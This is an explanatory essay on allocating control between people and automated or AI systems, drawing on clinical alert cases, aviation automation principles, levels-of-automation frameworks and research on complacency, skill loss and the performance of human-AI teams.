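# Allocating control between people and AI: design approaches beyond human-centred design

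## What does it mean to allocate control between a person and a machine?

Allocating control means settling which decisions and actions in a system are assigned to people, which are assigned to machines, and who may change the assignment or overrule the result. Engineers have faced this question since the first autopilots, mostly in aircraft, power stations and factories. It now also arises when software recommends treatments, steers cars or handles office work. Much of the vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how people interact with the other parts of a system.

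### One alarm, four questions

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's software flagged a newly arrived patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The patient was elderly and her blood pressure was dangerously low. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, followed protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids. But Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys weren't keeping up and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. This is Hart's account in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*; the hospital would not comment on the case.

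The software detected the problem, although Hart spotted the catheter. It is harder to say who decided on fluids. The software raised a flag, the protocol tied that flag to a treatment, and the charge nurse passed it on as an order, so nobody seems to have considered whether fluids were right for this particular patient until Hart objected. It was Hart's job to act and the physician's to overrule the order, and Hart's objection looked like defiance until the physician stepped in.

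Other hospitals have answered the same questions differently. At Stanford Hospital, a model recalculates each patient's risk of an emergency every 15 minutes from 31 measures in the medical record. When the score reaches 65 out of 100, the system alerts the patient's nurse and physician, who confer, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The hospital doesn't require any particular action. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) compared patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with patients who just reached it, because the two groups should differ in little except the alert. Emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests, taken together, were 10.4 percentage points less common with the alert. The estimate is rough (95% confidence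 interval 0.8 to 20.1 points), and deaths did not change significantly. The researchers tested the alert and the conversation together, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from the software.

At Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, software automatically calls the medical emergency team when a patient's warning score is high enough. According to *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score*, this cut the delay between a patient's deterioration and the team's activation, and outcomes on the general wards were better. Software also detects the danger at Stanford, but two people there decide whether to summon help.

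### Control, authority, ability and responsibility

Somebody has *control* to the extent that they can influence what a system does. *Authority* is permission, built into the system or given by rules, to take or overrule a decision. *Ability* covers the skill, information, time and tools needed to notice a problem, choose a response and carry it out. *Responsibility* means being answerable for an outcome, whoever or whatever carried out the action.

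The sepsis case pulls these apart. The software had no authority to order anything, yet it had a good deal of control, because its flag set the protocol in motion. Hart had the ability to see that the fluids were dangerous and very little authority to change the plan. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, described a related mismatch to Scientific American. Mitchell estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms, but hospital policy obliges the bedside staff to evaluate every one. They answer for the response and have no permission to skip it. (Kaiser Permanente replied that decisions remain with its care teams.)

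A sensible rule is that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. It is unfair to blame people for what they were not allowed to change, and unwise to give them authority they lack the means to use well. Designers can easily make the second mistake without noticing, because an override button looks like control. In an experiment that its researchers describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive care cases, sometimes with an AI prediction on the screen. With the best predictions, participants told emergencies from non-emergencies 53% to 67% better than they did unaided. With the most misleading ones, they did 96% to 120% worse, even on cases that nurses without AI handled easily. Participants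 always gave the rating themselves, so they had the authority to ignore the AI, but they could not reliably tell when they should.

Authority also includes permission to change the division of control itself. An airline captain may take over from the co-pilot at any time. A designer can build the same asymmetry into a car by letting the driver take back the wheel at any time but allowing the software only to propose a handover.

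### Watching a machine work

In *supervisory control*, a machine does the work while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. For example, software could adjust a patient's oxygen flow while a clinician sets the target and keeps watch. Airline pilots have worked this way for decades. This relieves people of routine effort, but someone who steps in only occasionally has to understand a situation they have not been handling.

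That understanding, called *situation awareness*, consists of knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Hart saw low blood pressure and a catheter, inferred that the kidneys could not clear extra fluid, and expected the fluid to reach the lungs. A nurse who sees only a risk score knows much less about what is happening and must work out what it means and what is likely to follow.

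The supervisor also has to know what the machine is doing. A *mode error* is an action that would suit one mode of a machine but is taken while the machine is in another. For example, a driver might lift a foot from the accelerator, assuming that cruise control is holding the speed, when it is only on standby. Mode errors can happen even when nothing malfunctions. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA, Charles Billings (1991) cites mishaps involving an Aeromexico DC-10 leaving Frankfurt and an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore. In both, the automation worked as designed, but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances.

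### Human-centred design as a standard process

Human-centred design is a design process that starts from users, their tasks and their setting, and tests designs with them repeatedly. The reference text is ISO 9241-210, from the International Organization for Standardization. In ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), the process has four activities, which a ward alarm can illustrate:

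1. Understand and specify the context of use, meaning the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings. For the alarm, this includes how many patients one nurse looks after at night.
2. Specify the user requirements. Nurses might need every alert to name the vital sign that set it off.
3. Produce designs, from rough sketches to working prototypes.
4. Evaluate the designs with users against the requirements.

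The team then returns to whichever activity the results call into question, and repeats the process until the design meets the requirements. ISO recommends this repetition because many needs emerge only during development, once people have a possible solution to react to. The standard counts people who maintain a system or rely on its output as "users", and it uses the term "human-centred" to include others whom the system affects, such as a patient who never touches the alarm.

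A chest sensor that UC Davis Health tried out in 2023 to track patients' vital signs shows what happens without the early steps. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that the alerts flagged a change without giving specifics. Before the rollout, nurses had asked how the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond, which are questions for the first two activities, but they got few clear answers. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

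Function allocation, the decision about which functions people, machines or both will perform, was once an explicit principle of this process. ISO's *Human-centred design processes for interactive systems* (1999), the predecessor standard, made "an appropriate allocation of function between users and technology" one of four principles. The 2019 edition omits allocation from its six principles: an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments; user involvement throughout; evaluation from the user's perspective; iteration; attention to the whole user experience; and a multidisciplinary team. Teams still allocate functions indirectly in the third activity, which includes designing the users' tasks and so leaves the remaining tasks to the machine. Evaluation can then test this allocation along with the interface. But a team could repeatedly revise an alarm's wording without ever asking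 whether an alert should trigger treatment at all.

### The pilot in command

Billings put that question at the centre. By 1991 accident rates in US air transport were level or falling, and automatic ground-proximity warnings had sharply reduced crashes in which crews flew controllable aircraft into the ground. But a new kind of accident had appeared, involving problems in how crews and automation interacted. Before accidents at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently failed to check that their aircraft were correctly set up for takeoff, and the device that should have warned them did not work. Billings suspected that the crews' habits had changed because this backup was usually reliable. The US airlines' trade association complained that the industry had no scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilot and machine.

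Billings offered one. It begins with responsibility: a human operator answers for the safety of the flight, and US regulations give the pilot in command nearly unlimited authority to meet that duty. So the human operator must be in command. The remaining principles come from asking what command requires:

- The pilot must be involved, either by flying or by managing the people and machines that do.
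- To be involved, the pilot needs a steady flow of information about the state and progress of the flight.
- The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail.
- The automation must be predictable, or the pilot will not recognise a failure as a departure from normal behaviour.
- The automation must monitor the pilot as well, because people also fail.
- Each must know what the other intends, since nobody can check an action without knowing its purpose.

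Most of this list is about ability. Billings gives the pilot authority to match the responsibility, then specifies what designers must provide so that the pilot can exercise that authority in practice.

Billings also wanted to keep people central because they can pick out signals in noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures no designer foresaw, whereas computers could do so only in narrow, well-understood domains. That comparison is now outdated. His argument from responsibility remains stronger because it does not depend on who flies better, although it does depend on society continuing to hold the pilot answerable. Billings acknowledges one limit, which is that a fully autonomous system is by definition not human-centred, since no person has a critical role in it after the design is finished. The principles therefore give little guidance for such a system.

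### Two axes instead of one

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the assumption behind the usual scales of automation that more automation must mean less human control. He plots the two on separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. His fullest example is a set of four versions of a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients.

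| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. A lock blocks another dose for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over 1 to 4 hours. | The patient squeezes a trigger. Sensors and machine learning set a suitable dose and prevent overdosing, the patient can find out why limits apply, and a control centre monitors hundreds of devices. |
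| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount. | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors, none of which measures the pain the patient feels. |

Shneiderman usually aims for high human control and high automation, with some exceptions. Airbags and pacemakers need high automation and low human control because they must act before a person could. Piano playing needs high human control and low automation because the point is to do it oneself. His example of excessive automation is the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. The manual did not mention the software, and pilots were not trained to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which is why jet engines will not go into reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground.

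Like Billings, Shneiderman bases his argument on responsibility. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he writes that people must be able to anticipate what automation will do because they are responsible. For the same reason, he objects to describing computers as teammates and wants designers to think of them as powerful tools.

The framework shows that more automation does not have to mean less human control, and everyday devices such as digital cameras support this. It is weaker as a measuring tool, because for now placing a device on the chart is a matter of judgement. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as research still to be done. The painkiller example also shows that "human control" is ambiguous. In the top-right version, the patient decides when to ask for a dose, while the machine controls the size of the dose and when to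 refuse it. The patient has a lot of influence but no authority over the limit, and a single axis for "human control" cannot distinguish the two.

### When the machine decides

Researchers disagree about whether human-centred design still suffices once the machine takes decisions. Critics argue that a process built around people using a product offers too little on the machine's own decisions and on work that person and machine do jointly. Related ISO documents give this view some support. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2020), a companion standard on the principles of interaction, leaves out the specifics of safety-critical systems, collaborative work and AI features, and an ISO report (2020) on robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems has a chapter on the changes that ergonomics standards need. Still, ISO reviewed the human-centred design standard in 2025 and confirmed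 it as current, and it has always presented the process as a complement to other design methods. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman defends human-centred design more strongly, blaming the 737 MAX crashes and stock market flash crashes on designers who put machine autonomy first. Much of the disagreement is about whether a machine's decisions are features of a tool, which its users can judge, or whether designers have to treat person and machine as one unit from the start.

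## How have engineers decided which tasks to automate?

The simplest policy is to automate everything a machine can do and leave the rest to a person. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) point out in the textbook chapter *Automation* that the person's job then becomes a collection of tasks that designers found too difficult or expensive to automate. The other two policies they describe are to give each function to whichever party does it better and to divide the work in the way that costs least. The economic policy needs accurate models, which are hard to build. Comparing abilities looks more practical, and the standard methods began with this approach.

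One example can illustrate all of these approaches. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Suppose a control centre wants software that detects conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close, and works out a new heading for one of the two. The software could suggest this heading to the controller or send it straight to the aircraft.

### The Fitts list

In 1951 Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, and several colleagues wrote a research plan for US air navigation and traffic control. It included a list of what people and machines each do better. People, they thought, were better at:

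- detecting faint sights and sounds
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule
- exercising judgement

Machines were better at:

- responding quickly and applying force smoothly
- repetitive work
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
- reasoning deductively, including calculation
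- doing many things at once

A designer using this list would give conflict detection to the software, because twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, and comparing them repeatedly is calculation on many things at once. Transmitting the heading is routine, so it would go to the software too. Choosing the heading is harder to assign. The geometry is calculation, but it takes judgement to weigh a storm that may be building to the north or a pilot's report of a sick passenger. The list doesn't show how to divide that task between the controller and the software, or what the controller should do when the software misses a conflict.

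Fitts and his colleagues anticipated that problem, though their warnings became much less well known than their list. They considered people poor monitors and urged great caution in assuming that a controller could watch an automatic system and take over when it broke down, because nobody can make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. They preferred to have machines monitor people and stop them from making errors such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

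The entries in Fitts's list have also aged. His group expected this and admitted that they could not foresee what machines would be built to do. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the later literature to see whether the agency's 1983 guidance needed updating. The reviewers, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), observe in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation* that AI now sometimes rivals or exceeds people at tasks once considered uniquely human. If designers allocate tasks only by comparing people with machines, they will need to redo the allocation whenever machines improve.

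Some practitioners doubted that any of this helped them. Robert Fuld argued from his own experience in 1993 that formal function allocation was a problematic and frustrating way to do practical design, according to Hancock and Scallen's *The Future of Function Allocation* (1996). Major textbooks still recommended it. Hancock and Scallen were less surprised by the criticism than worried that nobody had answered it.

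### Ten levels of automation

A list with two columns leaves out most of the designs that a control centre would consider, because the controller and the software can both help choose a heading. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten ways of dividing a decision. The middle column below paraphrases the scale as it appears in Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, a Georgia Tech report for NASA. The right-hand column applies the scale to the conflict tool.

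| Level | Division of the decision | Conflict tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it over for execution. | The controller works out a heading and enters it, and the software transmits it. |
| 2 | The computer helps by determining the options. | The software lists headings that would resolve the conflict. |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow. | The software marks one heading on the list. |
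| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it. | The software shows a single heading. |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves. | The software sends the heading once the controller accepts it. |
| 6 | The computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action. | The software sends the heading after a delay unless the controller cancels. |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did. | The software sends the heading, then tells the controller. |
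| 8 | The computer reports only if the person asks. | The controller has to look up the change. |
| 9 | The computer decides whether to report. | The software mentions only some of the changes. |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to act and whether to report. | The software also decides whether a conflict needs a new heading at all. |

The scale lets a designer state precisely who has authority over the heading. The step from level 5 to level 6 is especially important. If the controller is busy with another aircraft and does nothing, a level 5 tool sends nothing and the conflict remains, whereas a level 6 tool turns the aircraft. Dickerson and colleagues found that the literature overwhelmingly favours these two levels, known respectively as management by consent and management by exception. That finding gives designers limited guidance, because the two levels have opposite effects when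 the controller is overloaded.

The scale is much less informative about the steps before a choice. The hospital software in Seoul that calls the emergency team by itself sits at about level 7, but Stanford's alert is difficult to place anywhere because it detects a danger without proposing a treatment. A control centre tool that only flagged conflicts would be difficult to place for the same reason. The scale also gives no grounds for preferring one level to another. Because it has only one dimension, it encourages people to assume that more automation must mean less human control, an assumption Shneiderman rejects.

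### Four stages, each with its own level

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with the first of these gaps by dividing a task into four functions that match stages in how people process information. As Hornbæk and colleagues explain the model, a machine can acquire information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. The designer sets a level of automation for each function separately.

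For the conflict tool, acquisition could be almost fully automatic, with software combining radar returns and flight plans. Analysis could be too, since it consists of projecting each aircraft's path and flagging pairs that will come too close. The decision might sit at level 4, with one suggested heading. Action might stay entirely manual, with the controller reading the heading to the pilot by radio. A second design might also suggest one heading but hide every aircraft it classifies as irrelevant. Both designs are at level 4 on the 1978 scale. The newer model distinguishes them because the second automates far more of the analysis, and its controller sees far less of the traffic.

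Separating analysis from decision is also useful because, as Hornbæk and colleagues note, a system that makes decisions has to contain assumptions about costs and values, even if nobody has stated them. Software can predict that two aircraft will pass two miles apart through analysis alone, but choosing which one turns means weighing one flight's extra fuel against another's delay. A programmer has to put some weighting into the software. If a control centre treats the suggested heading as just a calculation, its staff may never discuss whether they agree with that weighting.

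The model also includes criteria for choosing levels. The primary criteria concern the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria are the reliability of the automation and the severity of bad outcomes. A designer would propose a level for each stage, check it against the primary criteria and then the secondary ones, and revise it. Johnson objects that designers have only general heuristics for these checks, such as the observation that automation can raise or lower workload depending on circumstances. Assigning a system to a level can also be hard. Hornbæk and colleagues classify a ground-collision warning as level 4, because the pilot may ignore it, but a system that takes over when the pilot fails to act could be anywhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on how much time it allows the pilot and what information it provides.

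### Does automating a task simply remove it?

All three methods assume that designers can move a task from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject this assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. (MABA-MABA is a nickname for the Fitts list, from "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that methods based on substitution cannot improve coordination between people and automation, because the real effects of automation are qualitative. It transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. In their view, refining the lists will not help, and designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

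Johnson makes the objection more concrete by pointing out that functions share component actions, so their workloads do not simply add up. Taking a function away from someone may save little effort if other functions still require the same actions. It may even create work, because the person now has to look for information they used to pick up while performing the function. An air traffic controller who scans the screen for conflicts also learns where every aircraft is, which ones are climbing and which pilots are slow to respond. If software takes over the scanning, the controller still needs that knowledge to judge whether a suggested heading is sensible, and must get it some other way. Johnson also cites a 1989 study by Earl Wiener of pilots flying an aircraft with advanced automation, in which the new equipment removed manual work but added mental work, and their workload increased.

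Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, give an example from outside safety-critical work. If a typewriter composed its own text, an author could edit the result and make it their own, but they would be editing rather than writing. The author's job would change, and it would not necessarily become easier.

This is a strong argument against treating an allocation as a forecast of how much work will be left, but a weaker one against allocating at all. However well the controller and the software work together, the control centre must still decide whether the software may send a heading without approval, and answering Dekker and Woods's question would not settle that.

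Wickens, the engineer David Kaber and others therefore defend levels more modestly, as a way to predict trade-offs. If the level of automation changes people's performance in a consistent direction, a designer can use it to anticipate a design's drawbacks before choosing it. The meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which Sadeghian and Hassenzahl summarise, supports this. Higher levels improved routine performance and somewhat reduced reported workload, but they also reduced situation awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. On this basis, moving the conflict tool from level 4 to level 7 should improve routine operation but make it harder to recover from a missed conflict.

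Those results partly support Dekker and Woods too. If automation only removed tasks, workload should have fallen substantially, and there would be no obvious reason for people to get worse at handling failures. Levels of automation seem to predict the direction of the change reasonably well, but not which habits a particular group of controllers will lose or what new ones they will need. A designer has to study the work itself to learn that.

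### What an effective allocation requires

If automation creates new work, designers have to allocate that work as well. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, account for this by distinguishing taskwork from teamwork. Taskwork is the activity that achieves the shared goal, such as keeping aircraft apart. Teamwork is the coordination needed when different parties do different parts of the taskwork, such as telling the software about a closed runway or checking why it plans to turn an aircraft towards bad weather.

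They then set two requirements. Each party must be able to perform every function it receives, and must also be able to handle all its functions combined, including the teamwork. The Fitts list addresses only the first requirement, and only for taskwork. A controller may be able to assess a suggested heading, coordinate with the neighbouring sector and handle an emergency call, but not all three in the same minute.

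The tasks left to people also have to make sense together as a job. Johnson's report, to which Feigh and Pritchett contributed, warns that designers who start from what the automation can do leave people with functions scattered across the work, which makes their role unclear. Automation can also handle only certain conditions. Someone has to notice when it is nearing its limits, and a sudden handover adds work when the person is probably already busiest.

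Another problem arises when one party has the authority to perform a function but another remains responsible for the result. If the controller both chooses the heading and answers for it, nobody else needs to supervise. If a level 7 tool chooses and sends the heading while the controller still answers for keeping the aircraft apart, the controller has to check what the tool does. Johnson treats this checking as work that the mismatch creates, although it may not be listed among the controller's duties. A person may also be unable to check properly because they lack the information or the means to judge the automation and intervene, which the researcher David Woods called a "responsibility-authority double-bind". Designers can look for such mismatches function by function.

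The mismatch can involve more than one person. One design that Johnson's team examined was a future cockpit in which air traffic instructions travel by data link directly into the aircraft's flight computer. The automation flies the new path, and the pilot is not explicitly assigned any of that task but is still expected to notice if something is wrong. If the conflict tool sent its headings this way, a controller and a pilot would both have to monitor a turn that neither had chosen.

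Feigh and Pritchett want designers to settle these matters deliberately, before they create the technology and its interfaces, while trade-offs are still possible. *Function allocation in complex systems* goes further and argues that allocation concerns the design of the whole work system, so the people who commission, sponsor and use a system should consider it along with its designers. That seems right for the conflict tool, because programmers alone should not decide whether a controller is responsible for headings the software sends.

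### Comparing allocations by simulation

Feigh and Pritchett point out that many important properties of an allocation appear only in the detailed dynamics of a simulation or of real operations. Designers who want to decide early cannot wait for a finished system to test, so Johnson and colleagues built a method for comparing allocations on a computer.

The researchers start with a model of the work that doesn't specify who does it. For an airliner's descent and landing, the top level contains the goals of flying efficiently and landing safely. Lower levels break these goals down into functions, such as controlling airspeed, and then into individual actions that read or change shared quantities. Next, the researchers assign each function to the pilot or the automation, and the model adds the teamwork actions that follow from the assignment, including the monitoring needed when authority and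 responsibility are mismatched. They then simulate the flight with a pilot who can handle only a limited number of actions at a time.

The team compared allocations on eight issues: workload, coherence, mismatches between responsibility and authority, interruptions, operation outside the automation's limits, the person's freedom to adapt to circumstances, the predictability of the person's work, and the performance of the whole team. Some measures are simple counts. Coherence, for instance, depends partly on how many functions belong entirely to one party. In one illustration, 14 of 21 functions did (67%), and in another, 15 did (71%). Other measures need the simulation, because the pilot's total workload can look manageable over a whole flight even if the pilot has too much to do for several minutes.

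They simulated arrivals at Los Angeles with four allocations, from mostly manual to highly automated. They varied the situation (a normal descent, a late one, a change of route and an unexpected tailwind), how far ahead the pilot planned, and how much the pilot could handle at once. This made 144 combinations, far more than anyone would want to test with real crews. A control centre could test the conflict tool in the same way, by simulating the same hour of traffic at levels 4 to 7 and counting the controller's checks, interruptions and overloaded minutes.

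The results of such a comparison depend heavily on the model. Johnson acknowledges that the coherence score reflects how the modeller divides up the work as much as it reflects the allocation, so only relative values are meaningful. Dekker and Woods's objection also applies, since a simulated controller won't invent a new routine unless somebody has programmed it. Simulation is probably most useful for ruling out bad allocations with little effort, and designs that score well still need to be tested with people.

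### What recent reviews offer for AI

Quantitative methods are still in the minority. Of the 123 sources in the Dickerson review, 24% used quantitative methods, 39% used purely qualitative ones and 27% used a mixture. The quantitative methods were not significantly newer than the others. Few sources mentioned the Fitts list by name, but the reviewers found its influence throughout, for example in the common advice to automate perception and routine work and leave decisions to people.

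The review says less about AI specifically. The reviewers regard agentic AI, meaning software that pursues goals with some independence, as close to the adaptive automation already familiar in aviation and process control, where the division of work changes during operation. For them, the main difference is who has the authority to decide. Nearly all the papers that discussed keeping people involved said that the human should retain that authority. The reviewers attribute this to machines' inability to exercise judgement and expertise, which fits poorly with their remark that AI now rivals people at tasks once thought uniquely human. An argument based on what machines can't do also gets weaker as AI improves, unlike Billings's argument from responsibility.

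Dickerson and colleagues also want methods that begin with all the actions a plant requires, without assuming who or what performs each one. Their example is a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. The reactor normally shuts down automatically, operators isolate the damaged generator, and natural circulation keeps water moving over the fuel without anyone controlling it. Automation could take over some of the operators' steps, but the operators would still need to understand what the rest of the plant was doing.

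The reviewers recommend simplified simulators for comparing such divisions. One, called Rancor, imitates a control room with different degrees of automation, and a companion model called HUNTER quickly generates large amounts of simulated human performance data. The tasks involve only practised skills and rule-following, so people who are not trained operators can take part, which makes large experiments affordable. But using only such tasks limits what the experiments can show, because an allocation often matters most in a situation that no rule covers.

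The review mentions large language models only as a proposal for future work and reports no trials of them. A model could perhaps stand in for the controller across thousands of simulated hours, but designers would first have to show that it makes the same mistakes as a person at the same moments.

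## How well do people work with machines that decide?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about the work left for people once most of a job is automated. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes its central observation, that the operator is left to monitor the machine or to take over from it. As Fitts's group had warned, people monitor badly, because attention drifts when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice, so the better the machine works, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. It is also odd that designers often install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well.

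### Monitoring and taking over

Human factors researchers call poor monitoring *complacency*. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as checking an automated system less often than one should, with worse performance as a result. The supervisor may fail to act on a real problem (an error of omission) or act on bad output (an error of commission). Both experts and novices become complacent, and reliable machines make it more likely. In one experiment, people noticed more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

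*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. More reliable automation can still make the system safer overall. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its supervisor catches 80 of the failures, so 20 get through. If a better version fails 10 times a year and the supervisor catches only half, 5 get through. But a designer who assumes that the supervisor will still catch 80% will expect only 2 to get through.

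There is less evidence on lost skill. A common example is Air France flight 447, which stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the automatic flight system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports that the accident investigators listed the crew's lack of any training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes. The crew could not have lost a skill they were never taught, so the crash supports Bainbridge's warning about takeovers better than the warning about lost skill. The airline association IATA now recommends that pilots practise manual flying regularly.

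A more direct measurement comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely during colonoscopies to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Their detection rate when working without AI fell from 28.4% before they began using it routinely to 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else, such as a different mix of patients, may explain part of the fall. There is stronger evidence that AI helps while doctors are using it. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

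### The lumberjack effect

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should improve performance in routine conditions but worsen it when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Onnasch and colleagues tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree means that the machine does more within a stage of the task or takes over later stages as well. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results too, and calculated how well the two orders matched. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 for a perfect match, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

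Averaged over the experiments, tau was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand. It was −0.29 for situation awareness and −0.24 for reported workload. These last two results were statistically borderline, and in two experiments workload rose strongly with automation. The results support Bainbridge on the direction of the effects. But tau is based on ranks and doesn't measure their size, so a designer still doesn't know whether a breakdown would delay an operator by two seconds or two minutes.

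For a designer, the most useful finding is that people performed worse after a breakdown when the automation had selected an action as well as gathering or analysing information. Across the six experiments that compared these kinds of automation, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. For the air traffic tool, the riskiest step would then be the one from flagging a conflict to choosing the heading. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay aware of a situation by choosing actions themselves. But they found this pattern after the fact, and some of the six experiments did not measure performance after a breakdown, so the pattern is tentative and worth testing further.

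Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most of these experiments tested students on laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 used anyone else. Routine performance improved with automation in the experiment with airline pilots, but got worse in one with military personnel working outside their own expertise. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people performed when they returned to manual work, and more automation made no difference. So when the meta-analysis appeared, its most worrying result had hardly any support from studies of professionals doing their own jobs.

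Jamieson and Skraaning then had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, an experiment reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). The crews' situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on handling failures didn't appear.

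Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the experiment never created the situation the lumberjack effect concerns, in which a crew's automated assistant stops working or suggests the wrong step. The automation was software that helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. It kept working when a valve in the plant failed, and a better assistant might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

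They also object that the measure of situation awareness asked operators which plant readings mattered most, since somebody can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They add that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the operators' own ratings suggested they felt more out of touch as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.

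The reply is convincing about this experiment, but it defends the theory only by narrowing it. Operators have to cope with whatever goes wrong, and it isn't always clear whether the automation has "failed". In the Frankfurt and Bangalore accidents that Billings describes, the automation worked as designed but was in the wrong mode. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) reviews three aviation events that don't fit a narrow definition of failure, and argues that definitions can also be too broad. The trade-off has reasonable support in simple tasks, but whether it holds for experienced crews in complex plants is still an open question, as Wickens and colleagues accept.

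### Are people with AI better than either alone?

Most research on AI advice has studied how people decide when to follow an AI that is working but sometimes wrong, rather than what happens when it breaks down. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 were kept. These contained 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 effect sizes.

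Hedges' *g* provides a common unit for comparing results from tasks as different as diagnoses and hotel reviews. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary, with a slight correction for small samples. A *g* of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
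|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

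If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average combination of person and AI at about the 41st percentile of what the better of the two achieves alone. Compared with people alone, the average combination is at about the 74th percentile. Which comparison matters depends on the alternatives. If the law requires a clinician to make a decision, the hospital can only choose between a clinician with AI and one without it, so the comparison with people alone is the relevant one. An organisation that could let the software decide alone should use the comparison with the better of the two.

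Neither average predicts much about a particular design. About 98% of the variation in the second comparison reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The largest known difference is whether the person or the AI was stronger.

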